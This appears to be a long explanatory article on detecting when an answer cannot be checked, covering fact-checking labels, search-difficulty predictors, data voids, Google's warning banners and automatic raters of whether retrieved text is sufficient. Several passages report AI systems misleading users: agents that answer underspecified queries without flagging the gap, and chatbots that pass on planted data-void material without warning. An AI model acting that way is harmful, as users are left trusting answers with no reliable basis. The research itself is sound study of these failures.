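# Insufficient-information detection: how systems find the queries on which a model's answers cannot be checked

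## What does it mean that a model's answer cannot be checked?

Insufficient-information detection is the attempt to recognise questions for which there is too little material to tell whether an answer is right, and to mark the answers as unverified instead of right or wrong. It has become a practical problem because language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produce fluent answers to almost any question, including many that nobody at hand could check. "Insufficient-information detection" is not a standard term. People working on search engines, fact-checking and question answering each encountered and named the problem independently, so the literature has half a dozen labels with slightly different meanings.

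A language model learns from a very large body of text which sequences of words are likely, and further training teaches it to respond to requests. On its own, it does not look anything up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

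The request is the *query*, and each date is an *answer*. Checking a date requires *reference material*, meaning documents, data or expert judgements that are independent of the model. It also requires a *verifier*, a person or system that compares the date with that material and gives a verdict. Kalai can be the verifier because he knows his own birthday, and his verdict is that all three dates are wrong. His real birthday is the *ground truth*, the correct answer used to judge the model's answers.

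Ground truth is not always available, but people who build benchmarks (standard tests for models) usually have it because they write an answer key along with the questions. They often leave the grading to an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) used a judge in the usual way, giving it the question, the ground-truth answer and the answer to be graded, and asking for "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". The study skipped this step for datasets without ground-truth answers. A judge without an answer key has to rely on reference material or its own training. If it relies on its training, the check amounts to comparing one model's output with another's.

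Many systems now use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search step finds passages that seem relevant and the system adds them to the model's input with the query before the model answers. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that fills in application forms from documents a student has uploaded. One form asks whether the applicant has ever had a felony conviction. If the student has uploaded no legal documents, the search finds nothing, the model returns a fixed code for "insufficient context", and the system asks the student to fill in the field by hand. In automated testing, this happened with roughly 15 to 20% of questions.

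### Insufficient relative to what?

The student knows whether she has a conviction, so the information is insufficient only relative to the folder of documents. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) formalizes this by applying the label "not enough information" to a claim *c* and a set of evidence *E* as a pair (*c*, *E*), rather than to *c* alone. The claim itself may be true or false in the world. Information is insufficient when the reference material at hand does not settle a question or claim either way.

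Whether an answer can be checked depends on the evidence a person has at hand, as the example of Kalai's birthday shows. He and his co-authors disclose only that the correct date is in autumn. A reader can therefore reject many answers, including 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but cannot confirm any. If the model had answered 12 October, Kalai could have said at once whether it was right and the reader could not, although the query, the answer and the truth are the same for both of them.

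Since the label depends on the evidence, new evidence can change it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" in *FEVER*, a large collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia. A sentence describing her as a Colombian singer seems to refute the claim, but they advised their annotators to choose "not enough info" because a person can hold two citizenships. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have changed the label to "refuted". *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a competition held after the collection's release, in which the organisers annotated new evidence that the competing systems had found and added it to the test set.

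### Five causes

A bare verdict of "insufficient" gives no hint of what went wrong, and the remedy depends entirely on that.

Sometimes the query leaves out a needed fact. If a pregnant woman asks whether a medicine is safe for her but doesn't mention the pregnancy, her question is clear, but no outside source can settle it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls such a request underspecified and separates it from an ambiguous one, where it is unclear which question the user means. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead counts ambiguous words as one type of underspecification, along with missing components and expressions whose meaning depends on the reader's perspective. In either case the system should ask the user, but current systems seldom do. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed key details from queries and gave them to deep research agents,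 which search and read many pages before writing a report. Most often the agents answered without any sign that they had noticed the gap. When they did acknowledge it, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

In other cases, the answer exists but the search missed it. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, looked for answers to 800 questions that the annotators of two datasets had marked unanswerable. One Japanese question asked at what age the American football coach Vincent Thomas Lombardi had died. The dataset had paired it with an article about a Japanese voice actor, although Japanese Wikipedia has an article on Lombardi that gives the answer, 57. Factual questions paired with the wrong document were the main problem in the study's five non-English languages, where they made up between 50 and 74% of each sample. In English, where the questions came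 from real Google searches, they made up a quarter, and the largest group (38%) consisted of queries too garbled or vague to have one answer. Many of the "unanswerable" labels in these datasets therefore resulted from the search step.

In the same study, a Bengali question asked who the father of Abdus Sattar Khan, a Bangladeshi space researcher, was. The annotator searched but found no document with the answer. A short obituary in The Daily Star, *Dr Abdus Suttar Khan*, gives his home village and mentions a wife and a daughter, but no other family. The varying spelling of his name probably made the search harder. This question illustrates the third cause, which is that no reliable source covers the topic. Search researchers use a related term, *data void*, for a query with few reliable or relevant pages. A failed search doesn't prove that no source exists, and some register in Khan's district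 may well hold his father's name. In other cases, we know exactly which document should contain the answer, but it doesn't. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined questions that companies' policies left unanswered. Of the relevant and well-formed questions, 95.7% were ones that a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to answer.

Some questions have no known answer. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, give the weather in 2050 as an example. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), researchers collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all independently judged unanswerable. Such a list needs a date because science may later answer some of the questions, and the weather in 2050 will be on record by 2051. No discovery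 will answer others, such as "would you rather" questions.

The last cause is a verifier that has the evidence but cannot work out what follows from it. Jain and Garimella gave a model a text about a scheme that lets local authorities keep part of the business rates they collect, and asked what the scheme is for. The model judged the text insufficient, although the function stated in the text is the scheme's purpose. Their other example is less clear-cut than they present it. A text reports that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question is how much the band earned from the tour. On one run the model judged the text sufficient, but on another it objected that $43.1 million was the band's total for the year. The dataset labels the text sufficient, but the objection is fair. Jain and Garimella themselves place sufficiency on a spectrum from ordinary inference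 to strict literal matching, so the verdict depends partly on how strictly the verifier reads.

Human verifiers have the same limits. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking model answers in food science, notes that verification depends on both what the system retrieves and what the user already knows. If the user does not know that a relevant fact exists and the search has not retrieved it, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

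Liu and colleagues tested whether models can tell why they are unable to answer a query. In some cases the query was ambiguous, in others documents were missing, and in the rest the documents contained the answer but the model could not work it out. The model had to choose whether to ask the user, search again or reason at greater length. The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, chose correctly 55% of the time. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous queries, but only 19% of the cases with missing documents and 20% of those beyond its own ability. For example, if a user clearly asks for a yoga class in New York and the model is given an irrelevant document about classes in London, it might ask whether the user meant London. All six models are now old, and their successors may well do better, but this error is still worth remembering because a needless question to the user is easy to mistake for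 diligence.

### "The model does not know", "the answer is wrong", "we cannot tell"

These statements concern different things, but people often confuse them. Saying that a model *knows* something is shorthand for saying that its training left it with something that favours the right answer over the wrong ones. An answer is wrong if it doesn't match the world, but whether we can tell depends on the reference material and the verifier.

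Whether a model knows an answer, whether the answer is correct, and whether we can check it are three separate questions. In the example of Khan's father, suppose Khan's daughter is available to check the answers. If a model never saw the name in training but guesses it by luck, she can confirm that the answer is correct, even though the model does not know it. A second model saw the name often enough to give it nine times out of ten, but outputs the grandfather's name on the tenth run. She can tell that this answer is wrong, though it would be odd to say that the model does not know the father's name. A third model learned the name from a Bengali web page that has since gone offline, and gives it correctly. If the verifier has only the newspaper obituary and cannot ask the daughter, we cannot tell whether the answer is correct, even though the model knows it. Treating uncheckable answers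 as wrong would penalize this model for a correct answer.

In practice the three often occur together. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which one could work them out. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a model will state plausible falsehoods after the first stage of its training. The rate should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. A fact that appears only once presumably also has little reference material behind it, so the same scarcity makes the model likely to err and the error hard to catch. This is only a tendency, and one still has to measure whether a model's own signs of uncertainty pick out the uncheckable questions.

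### Where the labels came from

The idea of a third verdict predates current language models. Researchers in textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had long used "neutral" for a sentence that the given text neither implies nor contradicts. In 2018, two datasets applied the idea to fact-checking and question answering.

For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues had annotators rewrite and distort statements from Wikipedia into 185,445 claims. In a separate step, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", now commonly shortened to NEI. NEI was defined to mean that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, but its working meaning was closer to "an annotator did not find evidence in a few minutes", because annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.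 Compared with expert annotators who searched all of Wikipedia for a sample of claims with no suggested time limit, the ordinary annotators had found about 72% of the evidence. Many of the sentences they missed were extra support for easy claims ("Akshay Kumar is an actor" had 34 more supporting sentences), and when the researchers reviewed 227 examples themselves, they found only four wrong labels.

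*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) did something similar for reading comprehension. Its dataset, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable from a given paragraph, although they aren't. One paragraph reports that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question is who discovered *Y. pestis*. The dataset counts this question as unanswerable because the paragraph doesn't name the discoverer, even though any encyclopedia does (Alexandre Yersin).

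Both datasets deal with single claims and questions, whereas a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs and mix true statements with false ones. To check such an answer, the standard "decompose and verify" pipeline described in *VeriFastScore* (2025) splits it into short claims, retrieves evidence for them and gives each a verdict. *VERISCORE* (2024) criticizes earlier tools for extracting everything in an answer, and extracts only claims that a source could in principle verify. It labels each claim either supported or unsupported. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a third verdict, "undecidable". *LLMPEDIA* (2026) labeled 20,092 claims from model-written encyclopedia articles as supported, refuted or insufficient, to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it does not address. *LLMpedia* (2026), the longer account of the same project,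 reports that 13.3% of the claims it tested could not be resolved using Wikipedia, compared with 19.1% for Grokipedia, another AI-written encyclopedia.

| Label | What it applies to | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A sentence and a given text | The text neither implies nor contradicts the sentence |
| Not enough info (NEI) | A claim and a body of evidence | The evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim |
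| Unanswerable | A question | For Rajpurkar and colleagues, the given paragraph lacks the answer; in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, nobody has it |
| Insufficient context | A query and the retrieved text | The text does not permit a definite answer |
| Undecidable, inconclusive | A claim in a model's answer | For Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, web evidence does not settle it, or the claim is ambiguous, partly correct or short of context |
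| Unverifiable | A claim in a model's text | In *LLMpedia*, the evidence cannot resolve it |

"Undecidable" is the broadest of these, since it covers faults in the claim as well as gaps in the evidence. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give the example of a statement that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". A verifier can have both figures and still not know what counts as small.

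"Unsupported" is the word most likely to mislead, because its meaning seems obvious but differs between papers. In *FactBench*, an unsupported claim is an incorrect one. *VERISCORE* has only two verdicts, so it also labels a claim unsupported when the search found nothing about it. Error rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

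## How do search engines recognise a query with few reliable results?

All of these labels are judgments about evidence that a person or program has already read. A search engine has only the query and a ranked list of pages, with a fraction of a second to assess them. Usually nobody has judged whether any of those pages is relevant to the query.

Search researchers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years under the name *query performance prediction*. They try to estimate how good a query's results are without *relevance judgements*, which are human assessors' decisions about which documents are relevant to the query. *Learning to estimate query difficulty* (Yom-Tov, Fine and colleagues, 2005) lists "missing content detection" as one application, meaning the detection of queries for which a collection holds no relevant documents. Most of the work instead predicts how well the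 engine has ranked the documents in the collection.

### Predicting a bad search

Some predictors use only the query and statistics about the collection, so an engine can compute them before it searches. The standard example is *inverse document frequency* (IDF), the logarithm of the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain a given word. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100,000 of them has an IDF of 1 (in base 10), and a word that occurs in 100 has an IDF of 4. The predictor averages the IDFs of the words in the query. A higher average predicts better results, because rare words often pick out the right documents better than common ones do. But if somebody invents a disease and publishes a single web page about it, the disease's name has the highest possible IDF, so the method predicts excellent results for that query.

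Other predictors use the results as well. The best known is the *clarity score* of Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*. To compute it, one takes documents that contain at least one word of the query and weights each by how probable the query would be if one drew words from that document at random. The weighted average of their word frequencies is a distribution P(w|Q), which gives the probability of each word *w* in text related to the query Q. One then compares it with P(w|C), the frequency of the same word in the whole collection:

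clarity(Q) = Σ P(w|Q) · log₂ [ P(w|Q) / P(w|C) ]

The sum runs over all words, and the result is in bits. Suppose "bank" makes up 0.1% of the words in the collection but 3.2% of the words in the documents for a query. It is 32 times as frequent as usual and contributes 0.032 × 5 = 0.16 bits. If "the" makes up 5% of the words in both, it contributes nothing. Documents on a single topic overuse a small set of words, whose contributions add up to a high score. Documents on a jumble of topics resemble the whole collection and score close to zero.

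In a collection of news and other documents, a query about changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits. The word "bank" contributed most to that score, although it isn't in the query. The query "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored 0.37, and the word "train" on its own scored 0.33. Adding two words that made clear whether the user meant railways or dogs raised the score for "train" above 1.4, but "railroad train dog", which mixes the two meanings, scored only 0.67.

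Cronen-Townsend and colleagues compared these scores with average precision, a measure of how near the top of the list the relevant documents are. On the test collections of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.58. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the queries in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. For average IDF, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.47.

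They also found queries on which clarity fails. One was about the finances of the telephone company MCI, but software had apparently expanded the name to "Multiport Communications Interface". The query had a high clarity score and an average precision of zero, because the documents it retrieved were coherent but unrelated to the company. Clarity cannot detect that a coherent set of documents is on the wrong topic or, for the same reason, that it is on the right topic but false.

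A simpler measure is the standard deviation of the scores by which the engine ranked the top documents. Suppose the top five documents score 20, 14, 10, 8 and 8 for query A, and 13, 12, 12, 12 and 11 for query B. The average is 12 in both cases, but the standard deviation is about 4.6 for A and 0.6 for B, so the measure predicts better results for A. *Predicting query performance by query drift estimation* explains why this can work for engines that match documents to queries by surface similarity. In those engines, a wider spread of scores can indicate less "query drift", the presence of documents on unrelated topics near the top of the list. A common version, normalized query commitment (NQC), divides the standard deviation by the score of the whole collection.

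Many newer systems rank with neural networks, which can match a query to a page that shares none of its words. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) report in *RAQG-QPP* that measures of spread work less well on these systems, especially where the network's scores fall within a fixed range. To compensate, they also run similar queries, some taken from a log of real Bing searches and some rephrased by a language model, and average the predictions. They give the most weight to queries whose results overlap most with the original's. On neural rankers, this beat the best earlier method of the same type by up to 30%.

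### Do the predictors work for a model's answers?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads the results, so the aim is to predict whether its answer will be right. Three recent studies have tried the old predictors on this problem, with modest success.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, 3,610 factual questions, each with the top two documents retrieved from Wikipedia. They graded the answers by their overlap with an answer key, then tested how well each predictor ranked them by quality. NQC was close to useless, with a rank correlation between −0.13 and 0.12 depending on the search method. The best single predictor, which represents the query and the retrieved documents as points in space and measures how tightly they cluster, reached 0.30. The probability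 that the model had assigned to its own words did about as well, and combining the two kinds of predictor raised the correlation to about 0.40. That is enough to sort a large set of answers better than chance, but I would not want to withhold a particular answer on that basis.

One of their examples shows why a passage's relevance is a poor guide to whether it will help the model answer. The question was who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, and the search found a passage about a player who had won the award a record six times, but the passage didn't name him. The model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without the passage but not with it.

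*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) tests ways to predict how much retrieved passages improve a model's answer. Across three sets of questions and two models, IDF and similar measures had correlations of roughly 0 to 0.1 with the actual improvement, and measures based on the retrieval scores had correlations of 0.1 to 0.2. A neural network given the question and the passages reached 0.50 at best, and one also given the model's answers with and without the passages reached 0.89. These networks were trained on 24,000 questions with known answers, which aren't available when answers can't be checked. A small predicted improvement is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the model could already answer correctly or that the passages were worthless.

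Some systems search several times before they answer. For two of these, *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) found that the predicted quality of the first search correlated positively with the quality of the final answer, but did not fully account for it.

Every question in the two 2026 studies of answers had an answer key, so their results measure how well a predictor separates easy questions from hard ones when an answer exists. Recognising that no good source exists is a different task, and the open web complicates it further because anyone can write the page that best matches a query.

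### Data voids

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the five kinds of data void that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd distinguished in a 2019 report. One arises when news breaks and people start searching before reporters have established much. After the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, searches for the town's name brought up pages that falsely blamed left-wing groups. Another surrounds newly coined terms such as "crisis actors", which at first appear only on the pages of the people who promote them. Data voids can also form around old terms when serious writers stop using them but the public keeps searching for them.

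Sometimes plenty of good material exists but uses different wording from the query. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate sets of pages with different political leanings. The last kind is the loaded question, such as whether the Holocaust happened, which reliable sources may not address in those words. A breaking-news void tends to close as more reporting is published, but the others can stay open for a long time.

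A data void can look like a successful search. The top pages may contain the exact words of the query, agree with one another and score far above all the others, and then both clarity and the spread of scores would be high. To detect such a void, a search engine needs some estimate of whether the sources are reliable.

### Google's three banners

Between 2020 and 2022 Google introduced three notices that appear above the search results. One is for results that may not match the query, one for results that may still be changing, and one for results that may come from poor sources. Google published little about when each notice appears.

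In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied Google's warning banners from outside the company. They collected social media posts from 2006 to 2023 that linked to a search, as people do when urging others to look something up. The posts contained 1.4 million different queries, mostly in English, on topics ranging from cricket to vaccines. The researchers ran every query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024 and recorded the first page of results. About 1% of the queries produced a warning banner.

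| Banner | Wording | Oct 2023 | Mar 2024 | Sept 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low relevance | "there aren't many great matches for your search" | 14,121 | 13,406 | 18,593 |
| Rapidly changing | "the results below are changing quickly" | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Low quality | "there aren't many great results for this search" | 301 | 221 | 0 |

Nearly all the banners concerned relevance, and long queries were the strongest predictor of these. The September 2024 count includes 6,081 banners of a new version for searches that matched no documents. The query "Biden zionist" got the rapidly changing banner on 17 October 2023, ten days after the Hamas attack on Israel, but no banner in the later waves.

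The low-quality banner comes closest to a warning about a data void. It appeared on about one in 5,000 queries (0.021%) in the first wave. It was more likely to appear when the results came from websites with poor reputations and when the query contained words associated with conspiracy theories, which is roughly what Google intended. But it was also erratic. Of the 301 queries that had the banner in October 2023, 154 had lost it by March, and 74 others had gained it.

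Some of that turnover was to be expected, because the results had changed. To look at shorter intervals, Robertson and colleagues repeated the 301 queries 73 times in June 2024, about four and a half hours apart. Forty queries had the banner every time, 166 never had it, and 90 had it only some of the time. Williams (2025), in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*, shows two screenshots of the results for "vril lizard", a mythical creature that supposedly controls politicians' minds. He took them within hours of each other, and only one has the banner.

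The researchers tried to work out what triggered the banner. For 25 of the 90 unstable queries, they found a single web page that was in the results whenever the banner appeared and absent whenever it did not. Combinations of three pages accounted for 67 of the queries, but there are so many possible combinations that some of these matches may be coincidence. The banner never appeared on queries that restricted the search to particular websites, even notoriously unreliable ones. The banner said that "some" of the results might be unreliable, and if only one website had been listed, it would have been clear which one Google meant.

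### How many voids did Google miss?

Robertson and colleagues trained a classifier on the 301 queries with a low-quality banner and 903 random queries without one, using the text of each query, the websites in its results and the page titles. They then applied it to all the queries and counted those for which it predicted a banner with at least 90% confidence. These made up 1.16% of the queries in the first wave and 0.44% in the second, which they report as 58 and 29 times the number that Google had marked.

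These multiples are less reliable than they look. The classifier learned to imitate Google's labels, which were erratic. In the test data, where a quarter of the queries had a banner, it found 78% of the queries with banners, and 92% of the queries it flagged had one. This implies that it also flagged around 2% of the queries without a banner. When only one query in 5,000 has a banner, half that error rate would be enough to produce all the extra voids. The 90% threshold must have reduced the error rate, though it is unclear by how much, and some of the "errors" are presumably voids that Google had overlooked. Two people checked the classifier's top 20 predictions and judged it the most precise of the three models they compared, but nobody checked its thousands of other predictions.

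The study also makes a second estimate that does not depend on Google's labels. It uses quality scores between 0 and 1 for 11,519 websites, which other researchers had compiled from existing ratings. A page of results counts as a void if its average score is 0.5 or less. By this definition, 0.83% of the queries in the first wave led to a void, about 40 times the number with a banner. The two estimates are similar in size, which gives some support to the view that Google missed many voids.

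But the scores rate whole websites, so they miss accurate articles on unreliable websites and mistakes on respected ones. The scores also leave out most of the web. In the first wave, only about 890,000 of the 1.4 million search result pages contained any scored website outside social media. Obscure websites are the least likely to have a score, and a data void may well consist entirely of them. An average score also doesn't show whether any of the pages answers the query.

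Google's banners and the website scores rarely flagged the same queries. In the first wave, only 17.9% of the result pages with a low-quality banner counted as voids by the scores. Either the scores missed most of the bad results that Google had found, or many of the banners were unnecessary.

### Why the low-quality banner disappeared

In August 2024 the researchers noticed that none of their test queries produced the low-quality banner any more, and the September wave confirmed it. Google had not announced the change. The results had hardly improved, with the average website score over all queries rising from 0.788 in March to 0.792 in September. Among queries that had carried the banner in both earlier waves, the average fell from 0.627 to 0.619.

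Google later confirmed the change to the technology newsletter Platformer. In *Google gives up on data voids*, a spokesman said that after an improvement in ranking the notice appeared "extremely infrequently" and had a high rate of false positives, so the company turned it off. Google declined to describe the improvement. The study's figures are consistent with part of this explanation. The banner was rare, and its small overlap with the website scores would be expected if many banners were false alarms. The claim of better ranking is harder to reconcile with search results that stayed much the same, although Google objected that the study's queries were not representative of ordinary searches, which the researchers acknowledge.

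The low-quality banner may have missed most data voids while also raising many false alarms. Removing it stops the false alarms but leaves users with no warning. Google suggested that users open the "about this result" panel beside a link, which gives information about the website from Wikipedia, but they would have to be suspicious already to do so. boyd told Platformer that not every data void is dangerous, but that dropping a tool against manipulators amounts to inviting them in.

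### "How many rocks should I eat?"

Three months before the banner disappeared, Google began showing AI Overviews to all users in the United States. A language model writes these answers from the search results, and they appear above the results. Within weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd overviews, some genuine and many fake. In one genuine case, someone asked how many rocks to eat, and the overview gave a serious answer.

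Google explained the error as a data void. Almost nobody had searched for the question before, and hardly any serious pages discussed it. However, a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The overview repeated what the article said and linked to it.

Google designs AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support, and this overview met that requirement. A verifier that compared the answer with the retrieved page would have marked it as supported. The system failed earlier, when it accepted one joke as an adequate source for a question about diet.

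Google reported more than a dozen technical changes in response. For example, it improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should get no overview, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and restricted overviews for types of query where they had not been helpful. It already aimed to show no overviews for breaking news. When Google withholds an overview, the user gets the ordinary list of links. Google stated that fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an overview had led to a violation of its content policies. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't measure how often overviews are wrong.

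In August 2026 Google's help pages still included *Reliable results on Search*, which describes the message "there aren't many great results for this search". It advises users to try more general words, or to come back later if the topic is new. The page has no date, so either it is left over from before August 2024 or Google has brought the notice back.

Many people now use chatbots that search the web for them instead of reading lists of links. A reader can see that a list contains two blogs and a forum, but can't see this once a chatbot has turned them into a paragraph. Guerra and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on data voids where they had planted material. The planted material appeared in 31% of the responses, and only 26.8% of the planted content that the chatbots used or cited came with a warning.

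## How can a system judge whether the retrieved text is enough to answer?

A search engine's predictors work from word counts and scores, but a retrieval-augmented system also has a language model that can read the passages and judge them before it answers. Many systems skip this step and treat a query as covered once the search returns a passage whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, examined 135 questions on Mexican financial regulation that had cleared such a threshold. AI agents judged that the passages for 35 of them lacked some or all of the facts needed for the answer, though no human expert has checked these labels. Earlier in development, a change to the search had raised the number of questions above the threshold from 25 to 44 out of 50, but only one more question got a passage that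 contained its answer.

Text can easily be relevant to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that the error comes from mistyped addresses and deleted pages is on topic but doesn't name a laboratory, while a passage placing the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, names one.

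### The definition

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the definition that later studies have built on. The retrieved text, called the context, is sufficient if at least one answer to the query is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer must be the kind of answer the question calls for, such as a location for a question about somebody's birthplace. The text must also allow a definite answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is not sufficient.

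This differs from *entailment*, the older test of whether *C* establishes that a particular answer *A* is the answer to *Q*. The sufficiency test doesn't need *A*, only the query and the text, so a system can run it before the model has written anything, and on live queries that have no answer key. Text that entails an answer is always sufficient, but sufficient text may not entail the answer in the key. For example, if two people share a name, the key may refer to one of them while the retrieved page describes the other. The page is still sufficient because it supports an answer to the query, even though that answer differs from the key.

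A test without a candidate answer can't return a verdict of "refuted", since there is nothing to refute. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) instead gives a verifier the question, a candidate answer and the passages, and the verifier returns a three-way verdict. The verifier first scores whether each passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither, and then combines the scores, because sufficiency depends on the whole set of passages. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone shows where the director of the film was born. Relying on the single most supportive passage would let through answers with a missing link, and averaging would hide one clear contradiction among neutral passages.

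Joren and colleagues discuss three kinds of difficult case. The first is the *multi-hop* query, which requires combining several facts. If the question is where Bob was born, a text that contains only the fact that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The reader may combine facts only through connections given in the text.

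An ambiguous query can still have sufficient context. Suppose the question is what sport Mia plays, and the text says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this as sufficient because the text answers the question whichever Mia the user means. But if the question is what country Ali lives in and the text says only that he lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if the text also said that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

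The text answers both readings of the question about Mia, but it leaves two possible answers to the question about Ali, which has only one reading. The verdict of "sufficient" for Mia is debatable, because the text doesn't show which Mia the user means, so an answer of "basketball" could well be wrong. Even when the text is judged sufficient, a system may still need to ask the user or give both answers.

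Text can be sufficient and still support a false answer. Joren and colleagues allowed this deliberately so that their label wouldn't require a ground-truth answer or depend on one being right. The CERN passage is an example, since Robert Cailliau, who helped build the early web there, has called the story of room 404 a myth. The satirical article about eating rocks was also sufficient context for the query that retrieved it, so judging sufficiency doesn't make up for the lack of reliable sources in a data void. Text can also be out of date. One benchmark includes a question about how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame joined the list in 2023, but an older page listing eight would let a system construct a definite, wrong answer.

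### The automatic rater

To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues wrote a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. The model receives the query, the retrieved text and the date on which it should assume the user is asking. It then works in four steps:

1. It lists the smaller questions that would decide the matter, including questions about assumptions hidden in the query and about any arithmetic.
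2. It answers them one by one.
3. It writes an explanation.
4. It outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

The prompt includes one worked example, which asks when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text says that the British Railways Board published the book and that the board operated from 1963 to 2001. These two facts give the answer, 2001, so the label is 1.

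The researchers tested the rater on 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had labelled. They made the set hard by including closely related text that didn't answer the question. They also tested FLAMe, a smaller model trained for grading, and two methods that need the correct answer. One of these checks whether the text entails the answer, and the other searches the text for the answer's words.

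| Method | Needs the correct answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without an example | No | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Search for the answer's words | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

Precision is the share of "sufficient" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of sufficient texts that the method labels sufficient. The entailment model has high precision and low recall, as expected of a stricter test.

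The best rater made 8 errors in 115 items, a sample so small that its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. The apparent benefit of the worked example rests on a difference of seven items. Other tests have given lower figures. In *SkillPager* (2026), a model judged whether excerpts from an AI agent's instructions were enough for a task, and it agreed with human labels on 82% of 96 cases. The model's three votes had split on half of these cases, so the sample was harder than average.

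In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) ran the original prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, using matched pairs in which only one side was sufficient to answer the question. For example, if the question was when the director of *Parasite* was born, they could replace the passage giving his birth year with one about the film's awards. Matching makes it harder for a rater to succeed by shortcuts such as counting passages or shared words. A rater gets a point for preferring the sufficient side and half a point for a tie, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784 over six datasets, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.540.

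For a rater that only outputs yes or no, this score is the average of its success rates on sufficient and insufficient texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro averages 0.93 on the 115 hand-labelled items. A much newer model scored lower than this on the matched pairs, which suggests that the 93% depends a good deal on the choice of test items.

Chen and colleagues also built a scorer that needs less computation and reached 0.837. It checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state resembles the state that sufficient text usually produces. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question, which is fast enough to run on every query. When they used it to decide whether each of twelve language models should answer, the average share of questions answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the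 text was insufficient and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient.

### Why most of the warnings may be wrong

Like the classifier trained on Google's banners, a rater that makes few errors can still raise mostly false alarms if insufficient text is rare. The published scores for the 115 items imply that the rater caught 49 of 53 insufficient texts (92.5%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 62 sufficient ones (6.5%). A figure in the paper's appendix implies 52 insufficient texts and 63 sufficient ones, which makes little difference.

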